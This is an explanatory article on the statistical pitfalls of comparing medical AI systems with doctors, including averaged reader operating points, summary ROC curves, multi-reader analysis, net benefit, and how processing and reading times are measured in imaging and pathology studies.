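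Among 100 diseased and 100 healthy patients, the system in the table makes 34 mistakes and each reader makes 45. The lower total shows that the system is better only if a missed disease and a false alarm are equally bad. If a missed disease is four times as bad as a false alarm, Reader A's 5 misses and 40 false alarms add up to 60 penalty points, and the system's 17 of each add up to 85. If a false alarm is four times as bad as a missed disease, Reader B has 60 points and the system again has 85. Each reader may have chosen a sensible threshold for their own patients.

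The size of the error depends on how far apart the readers are. Two readers on the same curve at (87%, 78%) and (78%, 87%) average 82.5% on both measures, less than half a point below the curve. Averaging therefore introduces little error when the readers all use similar thresholds, and plotting each reader as a separate point shows whether they do.

Oakden-Rayner and Palmer reanalysed several well-known studies, mostly by reading the doctors' results off the published charts. In the 2017 skin-cancer study, the dermatologists' average fell below the classifier's curve, but a curve fitted to their individual results had an AUC of 0.97, compared with the classifier's 0.94. Only 4 of the 22 dermatologists did worse than the average. In CheXNet, a study of pneumonia on chest X-rays, the average was close to the fitted curve, but the study had only four radiologists.

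### Summary curves

Oakden-Rayner and Palmer recommend a remedy from meta-analysis, where statisticians have long combined studies of the same test at different thresholds. They treat each doctor as a small study and fit a summary ROC curve through the doctors' points. The fit needs only four counts for each doctor (correct and incorrect calls on diseased and on healthy cases). It gives the group an AUC to compare with the system's, with a confidence interval that reflects the number of both doctors and cases.

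Drawing a single curve through all the readers assumes that they differ mainly in their thresholds. In *Selection with Variation in Diagnostic Skill*, Chan, Gentzkow and Yu (2019) estimated that differences in skill can explain 39% of the variation in radiologists' decisions about pneumonia. In their model, less skilled radiologists sensibly choose lower thresholds, because they are less sure of catching the disease and regard a miss as worse than a false alarm. If so, the readers with the highest sensitivity tend to lie on a lower curve than their colleagues, and a single curve will have the wrong shape. The AUC also covers thresholds that no doctor uses, so part of it is extrapolation. In a blog post also called *Docs are ROCs*, Oakden-Rayner mentions simulations in which summary curves still underestimated performance, but considers the curves much better than averages.

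Researchers can also obtain a curve for each doctor by asking for a score instead of a yes or no. This works well in fields where doctors already score images, such as mammography. In other fields, scoring is unfamiliar to doctors, and Oakden-Rayner cites evidence that their scores cluster at the two ends of the scale, which makes them little more than a yes or no. All 51 imaging studies in one review used such scores, including 31 studies of tasks that doctors do not score at work.

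### Comparison at matched sensitivity or specificity

A more direct approach is to set the system's threshold so that its sensitivity matches the doctors' and then compare specificities, or to match specificity and compare sensitivities. In *Artificial intelligence and radiologists in pancreatic cancer detection*, Alves, Schuurmans and colleagues (2025) compared a system with 68 radiologists on CT scans of 391 patients, 144 of whom had pancreatic cancer. According to OncoDaily's *Findings from the PANORAMA study*, with both at a specificity of 73.8%, the system missed 13 cancers and the radiologists missed 21. With both at a sensitivity of 85.6%, the system raised 48 false alarms and the radiologists raised 65.

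A hospital can interpret these results if it looks at the counts. The system described in the blog post *AI detecting early pancreatic cancer from CT scan* (2026) found 131 cancers instead of 123, which is 6.5% more. The post says that it detected 38% more, but 38% is the reduction in missed cancers.

Matching the system to the doctors' average specificity does not remove the averaging error. In the example with Readers A and B, a system on the same curve with a specificity of 77.5% would have a sensitivity of 87%. That is 10 percentage points above the doctors' average, even though the system would be no better at distinguishing patients with the disease from those without it. Researchers can avoid this error by comparing the system with each doctor at that doctor's own specificity and then averaging the differences.

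Saha, Bosma and colleagues (2024), in *Artificial intelligence and radiologists in prostate cancer detection on MRI (PI-CAI)*, compared their system with the average operating point of 62 radiologists. At the same sensitivity (89.4%), the system produced about half as many false positives. Some of this advantage may come from averaging, but probably not all of it, since the system also had a higher AUC (0.91 versus 0.86). The system had no such advantage over the readings radiologists had made in routine practice, when they could consult the patient's history and their colleagues. At a sensitivity of 96.1%, specificity was 68.9% for the system and 69.0% for routine practice.

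Some results avoid the averaging error because they do not use an average. In *Large-scale pancreatic cancer detection via non-contrast CT and deep learning*, all 33 readers fell below the system's curve for detecting a lesion, so no way of summarizing their results could have put them ahead in that test.

Merry and colleagues consider matching the best of the common methods, but object that it lets researchers choose which one or two points to compare. They propose a table showing which model or doctor would do best for every combination of prevalence and relative harm of false alarms and misses. In their example, two models and 15 specialists look for diabetic eye disease. One model is the best choice for screening a population in which 17.7% have the disease, if false alarms and misses are equally harmful. Of the patients this model refers, 41% have the disease, and a specialist is the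 best choice for assessing them if a false alarm is five times as harmful as a miss. The method's weakness is that it does not yet account for chance, and the best of 15 specialists on one test set will have been partly lucky.

### Readers and cases as samples

Multi-reader multi-case (MRMC) analysis deals with chance. It treats the doctors in a study as a sample of all the doctors who might read such scans, and the cases as a sample of all such patients. Suppose that four radiologists read the same 100 diseased scans and find 80% of them on average. Someone who treated this as 400 independent readings would calculate a standard error of 2 percentage points. But the four radiologists share the same scans, some of which are easy for everybody, and each radiologist brings the same skill to all 100. Leaving out a small remainder, the standard error is

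$$\text{SE} \approx \sqrt{\frac{\sigma_R^2}{R} + \frac{\sigma_C^2}{C}}$$

where $R$ and $C$ are the numbers of readers and cases, $\sigma_R$ is the standard deviation of true sensitivity between readers, and $\sigma_C$ is the standard deviation of difficulty between cases. With values of 8 and 30 points, the standard error is $\sqrt{4^2 + 3^2}$, or 5 points. The 95% confidence interval is then about 10 points either side of the average instead of 4.

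CheXNet's developers reported that their model was significantly better than the average radiologist. When Oakden-Rayner and Palmer accounted for uncertainty from the choice of radiologists, the four radiologists had an AUC of 0.73, with a 95% confidence interval of 0.66 to 0.83. The model's AUC of 0.77 is well inside that interval. *Impact of AI on Breast Cancer Detection Rates in Mammography by Radiologists*, a study with 17 readers, cites advice to use at least four readers and preferably more. Four looks like a bare minimum, because in the CheXNet comparison the choice of radiologists adds more uncertainty than the choice of scans.

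Petrick and colleagues explain that MRMC methods work for sensitivity and specificity as well as for the AUC. Researchers can therefore apply them to average sensitivity and average specificity. This gives a more realistic interval, but the averaging error remains, so the figure itself is still too low.

### Naming a skin lesion and deciding whether it is malignant

A large dermatology study shows how much the choice of measure matters, even with many readers. Julien Anriot and colleagues published it in *JAMA Dermatology* in June 2026, and its abstract is on cancer.fr as *Limits of Artificial Intelligence Models for Skin Cancer Diagnosis in Realistic Settings*. The researchers assembled 1,117 cases, deliberately including rare and atypical lesions. Each case had at least one ordinary photograph and one dermoscopic image (a magnified view through a skin microscope), along with the patient's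 demographic details and the lesion's history, according to The ASCO Post's *Expert Dermatologists Outperform AI Foundation Models in Real-World Skin Cancer Diagnosis*.

Between March 2023 and August 2025, 652 physicians took the test 1,092 times. They ranged from beginners with less than a year of dermoscopy experience to dermatologists with more than ten years. Each test consisted of 100 cases drawn at random from the full set. Three AI models were tested on the same cases. One was an older image classifier, and the other two were versions of PanDerm, a model trained on many kinds of skin image. One version received only the dermoscopic image, and the other also received the photographs and patient details.

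The main task was to assign each lesion to one of nine diagnostic categories:

| | Correct category |
|---|---|
| Physicians with over 10 years' experience | 74.2% |
| PanDerm, dermoscopic image only | 72.2% |
| PanDerm, with photographs and patient details | 66.3% |
| All physicians | 65.9% |
| Physicians with under 1 year's experience | 59.1% |
| Older image classifier | 56.7% |

The most experienced physicians scored highest, but only 2 points above the better version of PanDerm. Their scores had a standard deviation of 5.7 points, so if the scores follow a bell curve, more than a third of them would fall below PanDerm's average.

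The image-only version of PanDerm came first on the secondary task, which was to say whether a lesion was benign or malignant. Its balanced accuracy was 0.82, compared with 0.65 for the physicians, and its specificity was 94%, compared with 65%. The most experienced physicians had the highest sensitivity. The two tasks count errors differently. A doctor who mistakes one kind of skin cancer for another is wrong on the first task but right on the second, and the patient would probably have a biopsy with either diagnosis.

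Dermatology Times' *Real-World Study Finds Experienced Dermatologists Outperform AI in Skin Cancer Diagnosis* (2026) reports that physicians had higher sensitivity and lower specificity than the AI because they put more emphasis on not missing cancers. The published averages do not support this for physicians as a whole, though it may be true of the experts. Balanced accuracy is the average of sensitivity and specificity, so the image-only model's sensitivity must have been about 70% and the physicians' about 65%. The averaging error probably makes the physicians look somewhat worse than they were, but it is unlikely to explain the whole gap, because the AUC was 0.91 for the model and 0.78 for the physicians' consensus.

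The experts' lead in sensitivity is also weaker evidence than it seems. PanDerm operated at a specificity of 94%, which is high for a test meant to catch cancer. The curve in the worked example also has an AUC of 0.91, and it reaches a sensitivity of 95% at a specificity of 60%. If PanDerm's curve has a similar shape, a lower threshold would let it catch many more cancers, but it would also cause more false alarms. Researchers would have to compare PanDerm's sensitivity with the experts' at the experts' specificity to tell whether the experts are better at this task.

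Lowering the threshold may not catch every missed cancer, because a model may score some cancers so low that it misses them at any practical threshold. *Experienced dermatologists outperform AI in real-world skin cancer diagnosis* (McNulty, 2026) quotes the researchers as saying that many of the malignant lesions missed by both versions of PanDerm were acral, meaning on the hands or feet. They suspect that public training images include too few acral melanomas. They also note that their readers were mostly French and that the test included few patients with darker skin.

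*A multimodal vision foundation model for clinical dermatology*, an earlier paper by PanDerm's developers, reported that the model outperformed clinicians at detecting early melanoma. This result is compatible with the newer study, because detecting melanoma is closer to that study's second task than to its first.

### Enriched sets and missing healthy cases

Enriching a test set with diseased cases can change how people read scans. A radiologist who notices that half the scans show a tumour may call the next one positive more readily, whereas a model with a fixed threshold will not. In *Artificial intelligence–assisted breast ultrasound*, the researchers used 129 malignant and 129 benign cases and told the readers the ratio so that they would not have to guess it. All the readers therefore had the same information about the ratio, though their thresholds may still have differed from those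 they use at work.

Enrichment can also change the mix of patients in the set. According to the blog post on the pancreatic cancer study by Alves and colleagues, the tumours averaged 31 millimetres, 58% of the cancers were locally advanced or had spread, and surgeons could readily have removed only 13%. The study therefore provides limited evidence about early cancer, despite the post's title. Suppose a system finds 95% of advanced tumours and 60% of early ones. Its sensitivity would be about 90% if 13% of the tumours were early, but about 70% if 70% of them were early. Both figures would be correct, but only the second would be relevant to a programme that looks for early disease.

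The healthy cases matter just as much. Everyone's specificity is lower when these cases are difficult benign lesions than when they are obviously normal scans. If a set has no healthy patients, as with the journal cases used for MAI-DxO, participants never score by concluding that nothing serious is wrong.

### Mistakes that differ in harm

Two participants who make the same number of mistakes may do very different amounts of harm. Researchers later reviewed five of the false alarms in the pancreatic study, and OncoDaily reports that none of the scans was normal. Three showed other cancers, in the bile duct, the duodenum and the colon, and the original radiologists had considered all five suspicious. The scoring counted each as an error, just like a false alarm over a healthy pancreas, although these patients needed a doctor's attention.

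Van Calster and colleagues recommend a measure called net benefit, which requires researchers to state how much worse one mistake is than the other. Their example is ADNEX, a model that estimates the probability that an ovarian tumour is malignant, so that surgeons can choose between advanced and conservative surgery. A common rule is to choose advanced surgery when the probability is at least 10%. This amounts to accepting up to nine unnecessary advanced operations for each cancer treated properly, so each false positive counts as a ninth of a true positive:

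$$\text{net benefit} = \frac{\text{true positives}}{n} - \frac{\text{false positives}}{n} \times \frac{0.1}{0.9}$$

Among 894 women, the model correctly flagged 414 of 434 malignant tumours and wrongly flagged 164 of 460 benign ones. Its accuracy was 79%, compared with 49% for giving every woman advanced surgery. For surgeons who regard a missed cancer as nine times as bad as an unnecessary advanced operation, the model's net benefit was 0.44. Advanced surgery for everyone would have had a net benefit of 0.43, because it would have missed no cancers. The 30-point lead in accuracy therefore greatly overstates the model's advantage for these surgeons. The model is still useful, because the difference in net benefit is equivalent to sparing about 130 of every 1,000 women an unnecessary advanced operation without missing any more cancers.

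People can reasonably disagree about whether to accept nine unnecessary advanced operations per cancer. Clinicians from several countries proposed probability thresholds for advanced surgery between 5%, which means accepting 19 unnecessary operations per cancer, and 40%, which means accepting 1.5. Van Calster and colleagues therefore plot net benefit across the whole range, and ADNEX had a higher net benefit throughout it than giving either all or none of the women advanced surgery.

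## Processing time: when the clock starts and stops

A study's reported processing time can depend more on when the clock starts and stops than on how fast the model is. A system that classifies a slide in one second may take three minutes if the clock starts when the glass slide enters the scanner.

### Kinds of time

Studies use the word "time" for at least five quantities:

| | Clock starts | Clock stops | What it leaves out |
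|---|---|---|---|
| Model computation | Prepared data enter the model | The model returns an answer | Scanning, upload, preparing the data |
| Total machine time | The specimen or image is ready for the machine | The answer appears on screen | A person checking the answer |
| Reading time | The case appears on the clinician's screen | The clinician submits a decision | Examining the patient, usually writing the report |
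| Clinician time | A sum of minutes worked, so it has no single start | | Machine time and waiting |
| Turnaround time | The examination or request | A usable result | Nothing in between |

Suppose a hospital scans a patient at 4 pm. The images take 5 minutes to upload, and the model computes for 2 seconds. A radiologist opens the case at 9 the next morning, reads it for 4 minutes and spends 3 more writing the report. Model computation time is 2 seconds, total machine time about 5 minutes, reading time 4 minutes, clinician time 7 minutes and turnaround time about 17 hours. A model that computed 100 times as fast would shorten the turnaround by at most 2 seconds.

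*Effects of artificial intelligence implementation on efficiency in medical imaging*, a 2024 systematic review, found 33 studies of how AI affected the time clinicians took. Some measured reading time, some the time from the end of the scan to the finished report, and some the length of a whole procedure such as a colonoscopy. Seventeen did not explain how they obtained their times. AI saved time in 22 studies, significantly in 13 of them, and saved none in 8. In the other 3, clinicians consulted the AI after their normal reading, so it could only add time.

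The review *Improving Early Prostate Cancer Detection Through Artificial Intelligence* could not combine time measurements across studies, because few studies reported them and their definitions differed. With AI, reporting time fell from 170 to 66 seconds in one study and rose from 4.03 to 4.66 minutes in another.

Even an accurate reading time covers only part of a clinician's work. *Reading Times of Common Musculoskeletal MRI Examinations* notes that switching between tasks and work other than interpreting images can take up to half of a radiologist's working time.

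### FOCUS and tissue from brain surgery

During an operation on a brain tumour, staff freeze, cut and stain a piece of tissue, and a pathologist examines this frozen section while the surgeon waits. Liu, Guo and colleagues (2026), in *FOCUS*, describe a model that classifies such slides. They measured its processing time on three computers and added an estimate for scanning:

| | Shortest | Longest |
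|---|---|---|
| Scanning the slide (estimate) | 60 s | 90 s |
| Preprocessing | 96 s | 138 s |
| Prediction | 1 s | 1 s |
| Total | 157 s (2.6 min) | 229 s (3.8 min) |

Preprocessing means finding the tissue in the image, cutting it into thousands of small patches and, presumably, running the large network that converts each patch into numbers. Only the final step, after preprocessing, takes one second.

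Liu and colleagues put conventional review at 5 to 10 minutes, with another 5 to 10 if the pathologist consults a senior colleague. On these figures, the AI pathway is 1.3 to 3.8 times as fast as conventional review without a consultation, and 2.6 to 7.6 times as fast as review with one. If only the prediction step were timed, the AI would appear at least 300 times as fast as conventional review without a consultation.

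The human times are the weak part of this comparison because Liu and colleagues give no measurement or source for them. In the accompanying reader study, six neuropathologists read 345 slides with and without FOCUS, but the paper reports no times for those readings.

Pathologists can be much quicker than 5 minutes, at least on an easier task. Xu, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *A Breast Vision Pathology Foundation Model for Real-world Clinical Utility*, timed eight pathologists who decided whether frozen sections of breast tissue were malignant. Without AI, they averaged 80 seconds per case. A pathologist working at that speed would finish before FOCUS, so its claimed advantage depends on the estimate of 5 to 10 minutes. That estimate could well be right, because naming a brain tumour is harder than judging whether breast tissue is malignant, and the estimate may include steps that Xu and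 colleagues did not time.

Some studies rely on estimates for both of the times they compare. In *NV-Reason-CT* (2026), radiologists reported needing an average of 26.25 minutes to interpret a CT scan and prepare the report, and 13.13 minutes when they could copy and edit a model's draft. Including the report makes this a more useful measure than reading time alone. However, the times are self-reported, and radiologists who liked the draft may have overestimated how much time it saved.

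### Whether a pathologist still reads the slide

Liu and colleagues intend FOCUS to give a second opinion, which a local pathologist then reviews. If the pathologist waits for the model and then reads the slide as usual, the total is 7.6 to 13.8 minutes. If the pathologist starts reading the digital slide as soon as the scanner has finished, the model runs in the background and the total is 6 to 11.5 minutes, plus the time to look at the model's answer. Either way, routine cases take slightly longer than without AI. FOCUS could still save time on difficult cases if its answer made the senior consultation unnecessary, but Liu and colleagues have not tested this, and they leave the feasibility of the complete workflow to future studies.

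Failed runs also add to processing time. The researchers developed the model using only slides without major scanning faults such as blur. In an operating theatre, a blurred slide has to be scanned again. If staff noticed the problem only after the analysis, that patient's result would take 5 to 8 minutes instead of 2.6 to 3.8.

The surgeon's wait also includes the time to transport and prepare the tissue. Xu and colleagues write that in their hospitals, the pathologist's review sometimes accounts for nearly a third to a half of the wait. If the same is true of brain surgery, replacing a 7.5-minute review with a 3.2-minute FOCUS review that nobody checked would shorten the review by 57% but the wait by only 19% to 29%.

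### Means and medians in the breast-ultrasound study

*Artificial intelligence–assisted breast ultrasound* measured radiologists' times properly. The workstation started timing when a case appeared and stopped when the radiologist submitted a decision. In between, the radiologist looked at still images, decided whether to recall the patient, drew a box around the lesion and gave it a score. With AI, the median time per case fell by 3 seconds, from 6.0 to 3.0, and the mean fell by 18.5 seconds, from 28.0 to 9.5.

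A few long cases can produce this pattern. In the following invented set of 100 cases, the medians and means match the published ones:

| | Without AI | With AI | Total saved |
|---|---|---|---|
| 90 ordinary cases | 6 s each | 3 s each | 270 s |
| 10 long cases | 226 s each | 68 s each | 1,580 s |
| Median | 6.0 s | 3.0 s | |
| Mean | 28.0 s | 9.5 s | |

The ten long cases account for 85% of the time saved but have no effect on the median. They might be the hardest cases, where help is most useful, or the radiologist might have answered the phone during them. An automatic log does not separate thinking time from interruptions.

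Total workload depends on the mean time per case, whereas the median describes a typical case. At the mean speed, reading the study's 258 cases would take about two hours without AI and 41 minutes with it. Using the medians would give 26 and 13 minutes, which is far too low. *A Clinically Validated Foundation Model for Comprehensive Lung Pathology Interpretation* (2026) reports that AI cut pathologists' median time from 95 to 76 seconds, and suggests that this could increase throughput. Mean times would be a better basis for estimating throughput, which also depends on the rest of the service.

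Both savings are small relative to a whole ultrasound examination, which the researchers put at 10 to 15 minutes, including scanning the patient and writing the report. The larger saving, 18.5 seconds, is 2% to 3% of that time.

### Differences between readers and between cases

The times of the six radiologists in the ultrasound study differ a lot. The table gives each one's median, with the range of the middle half of their readings in brackets:

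| | Without AI | With AI |
|---|---|---|
| Reader 1 | 9 s (4–40) | 3 s (2–4) |
| Reader 2 | 3.0 s (1.9–6.2) | 2.4 s (1.9–4.3) |
| Reader 3 | 5.7 s (4.0–8.5) | 5.2 s (3.5–8.6) |
| Reader 4 | 3.6 s (2.7–5.3) | 2.7 s (2.0–4.9) |
| Reader 5 | 2.6 s (2.0–4.0) | 2.0 s (1.6–2.8) |
| Reader 6 | 2.1 s (1.7–3.2) | 2.2 s (1.5–3.4) |

Reader 1's median fell by 6 seconds, and no other reader's fell by as much as 1 second. The changes for Readers 3 and 6 were not statistically significant. Reader 1 may also account for most of the fall in the mean. If the other five readers averaged 6 seconds per case without AI, Reader 1 must have averaged 138 seconds for the overall mean to be 28 seconds.

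The headline median of 6.0 seconds also conflicts with the per-reader figures, which imply that at least 58% of all unaided readings took less than 6.0 seconds. The median of the individual readings must therefore be lower. The 6.0 may be the median of some average across readers, but it is reported as the median "across all readings".

*MSK-LLaVA* (2026), a study of a model that finds fractures on X-rays, reports its times more fully. Three readers each judged 116 cases with and without the model. With the model, the pooled median fell from 38 to 31 seconds. Two readers' medians fell, from 62 to 52.5 seconds and from 39 to 19.5, while the third's rose from 25 to 27. The researchers also compared geometric means, in which halving a 4-minute reading counts the same as halving a 10-second one, so a few long cases cannot dominate. After adjustment for reader and reading order, readings with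 the model took 0.84 times as long as readings without it (95% confidence interval 0.75 to 0.94). The interval reflects chance in the choice of cases but not in the choice of readers, of whom there were only three.

*Efficacy of Fine-Tuned Large Language Model in CT Protocol Assignment* simply reports each reader's total time. A language model that helped choose scan settings cut a radiologist's total from 7,155 to 6,314 seconds and a trainee's from 10,926 to 9,446 seconds. These totals are easy to convert to hours of work, and the paper also plots the individual times.

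The time saved also varies between cases. In *Impact of AI on Breast Cancer Detection Rates in Mammography by Radiologists*, AI saved an average of 18.0 seconds on mammograms without cancer and 11.1 seconds on those with cancer. The standard deviation was about 34 seconds in both groups. If the savings followed a bell curve, roughly 30% of the readings without cancer and 37% of those with cancer would have taken longer with AI.

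*Nationwide real-world implementation of AI for cancer detection in population-based mammography screening* reports that radiologists in Germany spent a mean of 39 seconds on examinations the AI had tagged as normal and 67 seconds on the others. This gap does not show how much time the tags saved, because radiologists probably read clearly normal mammograms faster anyway, and the researchers could not measure reading time in the group without AI.

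Researchers should also report times separately for correct and incorrect answers. A reader who quickly accepts a wrong suggestion saves time, but the patient gets a wrong diagnosis. The AI in the ultrasound study misclassified 33 lesions. For each of these lesions, a median of three of the six radiologists were right without AI, compared with two with AI. If the radiologists also read these cases faster with AI, some of the reported time saving came from accepting its mistakes. The published timing table does not separate these cases from the rest.

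### Reading the same cases twice

All six radiologists in the ultrasound study read the cases without AI first and with AI two weeks later. By the second session they had practised with the software and may have remembered some lesions. Both would make them faster, and that gain would appear as an effect of the AI. The researchers chose this order so that the AI's output could not influence the unaided readings, which is reasonable for measuring accuracy but biases the timing result in favour of AI. Reader 1's times had a wide spread in the first session and a narrow one in the second, which could partly reflect the reader getting used to the task.

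Xu and colleagues used a crossover design, in which half the pathologists started with AI and half without, and waited four weeks between sessions. Their results make it possible to estimate the effect of practice. Pathologists who started without AI went from 160.7 seconds per case to 134.3 with it, a saving of 26.4 seconds. Those who started with AI took 131.7 seconds and then 155.1 without it, a difference of 23.4. Practice increases the apparent saving in one group and reduces it in the other. If it had the same effect in both, then

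$$\text{AI effect} = \frac{26.4 + 23.4}{2} = 24.9 \text{ s}, \qquad \text{practice effect} = \frac{26.4 - 23.4}{2} = 1.5 \text{ s}$$

Practice therefore mattered little in that study. It could matter more when readers are new to the software or when each case takes only a few seconds.

Reported percentages also need checking. Xu and colleagues report that the overall mean time fell from 158 to 133 seconds, a reduction of 18.8%. The correct figure is 15.8%, because the 25 seconds saved should be divided by the original 158 seconds, and 18.8% is the result of dividing by 133.

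### Hardware, batches and the number of steps

An AI system's processing time depends on the computer it runs on. FOCUS took 43% longer on the slowest of the three computers than on the fastest, and a small hospital is more likely to own one like the slowest.

The reported processing time also depends on how many scans the computer handles at once. If a graphics processor analyses 64 scans together in 16 seconds, a developer can report 0.25 seconds per scan, although no result is ready that quickly. A doctor with one urgent scan may have to wait for the whole batch.

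Researchers can also exclude computing time that overlaps with other work. In *A Deployment-Friendly Foundational Framework for Efficient Computational Pathology* (2026), the LitePath model analysed the next cases while the pathologist read the current one, so its computing time was not counted. This is realistic for a tray of routine slides but not for a single frozen section, because there is no earlier case to read while the model runs.

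Language-model systems add another source of variation because they may take many steps on one case. A system such as MAI-DxO, which asks questions, orders tests and runs an internal debate, has to finish one step before it can start the next. At 10 seconds per step, a case that needs 5 steps takes 50 seconds and one that needs 40 takes almost 7 minutes. Difficult cases tend to need more steps, so the mean can again be much higher than the median. Running several panels in parallel multiplies the computation, but the user waits only for the slowest panel.

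Simulated cases also remove most of the waiting. MAI-DxO and the physicians it was tested against received test results almost immediately, whereas a real biopsy result can take days. The physicians' average of 11.8 minutes per case therefore measures working time and is a poor guide to how soon a patient would have a diagnosis.

### What "100 times faster" would have to mean

*Enhancing Radiologist Productivity with Artificial Intelligence in Magnetic Resonance Imaging (MRI)* repeats a claim that a model for measuring the aortic root and valve was on average 100 times as fast as expert cardiologists. This may be true of the measuring alone. Suppose a cardiologist needs 10 minutes to measure the images and the model needs 6 seconds. If the scan takes 40 minutes and the report another 5, the model cuts the whole process from 55 minutes to about 45, making it 1.2 times as fast.

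An AI system is 100 times as fast as clinicians at a task only if the clinicians' total time on the same set of cases is 100 times as long. Researchers must measure both times from the same starting event to an equally usable result. The system's time must include failed runs and any checking its answers need before someone can act on them.

FOCUS could not meet this definition on any computer. Conventional review takes 5 to 10 minutes, a hundredth of which is 3 to 6 seconds, and scanning the slide alone takes at least 60 seconds. Even with instantaneous computation, the AI pathway would be at most 10 times as fast as conventional review.

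If a clinician checks every answer and each check takes a tenth of the original reading time, the model can cut clinician time at most tenfold, however fast it runs. The ratio of the model's speed to the clinicians' is also hard to interpret without the accuracy of both, since clinicians can work faster too if they accept more mistakes.

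## Accuracy at a given amount of time

The speed–accuracy trade-off is the loss of accuracy when the same reader or system gets less time per case. A study that tests a radiologist at one speed measures only one point on that radiologist's curve of accuracy against time per case. A finding that an AI system is more accurate than a radiologist therefore holds only for the speeds at which the researchers tested them.

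### Glimpses and longer looks

Psychologists have studied accuracy at very short viewing times by flashing medical images at radiologists. *Comparable prediction of breast cancer risk from a glimpse* (Raat, Farr and colleagues, 2021) collects results from several earlier experiments and expresses accuracy as $d$, the measure of a reader's skill in the bell-curve model. The last column converts $d$ into the sensitivity of a reader with equal specificity.

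| Images | Viewing time | $d$ | Sensitivity and specificity |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chest X-rays | 0.2 s | 1.0 | 69% |
| Chest X-rays | Free viewing | 2.5 | 89% |
| Mammograms | 0.25 s | about 1 | 69% |
| Mammograms | 0.5 s | 1.14 | 72% |
| Mammograms | Free viewing | 1.9 | 83% |

Radiologists reached about half of their eventual $d$ on mammograms within a quarter of a second. Their $d$ rose little with another quarter of a second and much more with free viewing.

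Extra time seems to help only if readers use it to search the image. Raat and colleagues showed 16 radiologists each mammogram for half a second. Another 11 radiologists could look for as long as they liked, but had to answer from their first impression without searching for abnormalities. They did not do consistently better than the first group.

Accuracy at a given viewing time also depends on training. In *Spotting lesions in thorax X-rays at a glance*, radiologists did far better than chance after 200 milliseconds, whereas medical students were still close to guessing after 500. A student may therefore need much more time than a radiologist to reach the same accuracy, or may never reach it.

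### CAMELYON16: one minute or fourteen

The best-known example of the trade-off is CAMELYON16, a competition that ran from 2015 to 2016. Twenty-three teams submitted 32 algorithms for detecting breast cancer that had spread to the lymph nodes. In 2017, the organisers published the algorithms' results on 129 slides, 49 of which contained cancer, along with two human baselines on the same slides.

Eleven pathologists went through the slides in a session planned for two hours. The limit was flexible, and they took between 72 and 180 minutes. Another pathologist worked without a time limit and took about 30 hours.

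| | Time per slide | Sensitivity | Specificity | AUC |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Eleven pathologists, two-hour session | 56 s (median) | 62.8% | 98.5% | 0.810 |
| One pathologist, no time limit | 14 min | 93.8% | 98.7% | 0.966 |
| Best algorithm | – | – | – | 0.994 |
| Top five algorithms, average | – | – | – | 0.960 |

The best algorithm's AUC was 0.184 higher than that of the eleven pathologists, and seven algorithms did significantly better than the group. The best algorithm's AUC was only 0.028 higher than that of the pathologist who had no time limit, with overlapping confidence intervals, and 30 of the 32 algorithms had a lower AUC than that pathologist. Depending on the comparison used, a report could conclude that AI clearly beat pathologists or that the best few systems were about as good as one pathologist.

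The pathologist without a time limit found about 46 of the 49 slides with cancer, while the eleven with a limit found about 31 on average. Both baselines had about one false alarm among the 80 healthy slides, so the gap is not due to different thresholds for calling a slide cancerous. The eleven probably overlooked small deposits rather than seeing them and judging them harmless.

Their AUC also supports this. The pathologists rated each slide on a five-step scale from "definitely normal" to "definitely tumor". If they had answered only yes or no, their AUC would have been the average of sensitivity and specificity, 0.807. It was 0.810, so the finer ratings added almost nothing. A pathologist who overlooks a deposit will rate the slide normal as confidently as a healthy one, so changing the threshold cannot recover the missed deposit.

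The two human rows differ in more than time, though. The result without a time limit came from one pathologist with more than ten years of experience, whose individual skill could explain part of the lead, but probably not all of it. AUCs among the eleven ranged from 0.738 to 0.884, so their standard deviation was probably roughly 0.05, which would put 0.966 about three standard deviations above their average.

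The eleven also looked at glass slides through a microscope, while the other pathologist viewed scanned slides on a screen at high magnification. That pathologist had to mark every deposit, which requires a systematic search and takes longer than giving a yes or no, so fourteen minutes overestimates the time needed for the decision alone. The difference in time probably explains some of the 31-point difference in sensitivity, but the data do not show how much.

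The organisers argued that reading without a time limit does not fairly measure routine diagnosis. Before the competition, they tried the task with four pathologists and chose two hours as a realistic limit. Their argument is strong for comparing an algorithm with ordinary practice, because few hospitals could have a pathologist spend most of a working week on 129 slides.

The two-hour session also differed somewhat from ordinary practice. At work, a pathologist who is unsure about a slide can order a stain that makes cancer cells easier to see, but the participants could not. More importantly, 56 seconds per slide reflects how many slides a hospital expects its pathologists to read, which it could change. If a sensitivity of 62.8% is too low, the hospital could buy an algorithm or give its pathologists more time.

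The fast baseline is the right one for predicting what an algorithm would add at the current pace. The slow baseline is needed to support a claim that an algorithm recognises cancer better than pathologists can. A third group with two or three minutes per slide would have been more useful than either, because many hospitals could sustain that pace and nobody knows how much of the missing sensitivity the extra time would recover.

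### Thirty seconds per chest CT

Cao, Zhang and colleagues (2024), in *Bootstrapping Chest CT Image Understanding by Distilling Knowledge from X-ray Expert Models*, made a similar comparison with a single radiologist, who had more than ten years of experience. The radiologist looked for abnormalities in 200 chest CT scans in one continuous session, without information about the patients. The radiologist took about 30 seconds per scan, compared with the usual 3 to 4 minutes for a complete report, including the writing. The model took less than a second.

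The radiologist's positive calls were more often correct, but the model found more of the abnormalities in most tasks. Cao and colleagues suggest that the intense workload reduced the radiologist's performance on some tasks, and present this as a reason to develop AI assistance. It is also a reason to doubt that the result would hold if the radiologist worked at normal speed.

The study's reference standard makes this concern more serious. Cao and colleagues took the correct answers from the reports that radiologists had written for the patients in routine practice. When the hurried radiologist missed an abnormality, another radiologist working at an ordinary pace had already reported it. The reports will contain some mistakes, but any disagreement with a report counted against the model, so the study could not have shown the model to be more accurate than routine reporting.

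Fatigue may also have contributed. A reanalysis described in AuntMinnieEurope's *radiology interpretation performance may slip late in sessions* found that performance changed over long reading sessions, with the largest effect in a set of 100 chest CT scans with limited time per case. The radiologist in the study by Cao and colleagues read twice as many, so the study's results cannot separate the effect of short viewing times from that of a long session.

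The two speeds also make it easy to pair a reading time with an accuracy measured at a different speed. The radiologist was at least 30 times slower than the model at 30 seconds per scan, and would be at least 180 times slower at the 3 to 4 minutes of routine practice. Quoting the second ratio with the accuracy from the 30-second readings would be a mistake, because no radiologist in the study was both that slow and that inaccurate. Pairing one CAMELYON16 pathologist's 14 minutes with the others' 62.8% sensitivity would be the same mistake.

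### A fast specialist and a slow resident

Comparing different readers can give a misleading idea of the trade-off. In *Artificial Intelligence Application in Skull Bone Fracture with Segmentation Approach* (Lu, Wang and colleagues, 2024), six doctors and an AI model looked for skull fractures in 671 CT scans, 170 of which showed one. These are their results without AI assistance:

| | Time per case | Sensitivity | Specificity |
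|---|---|---|---|
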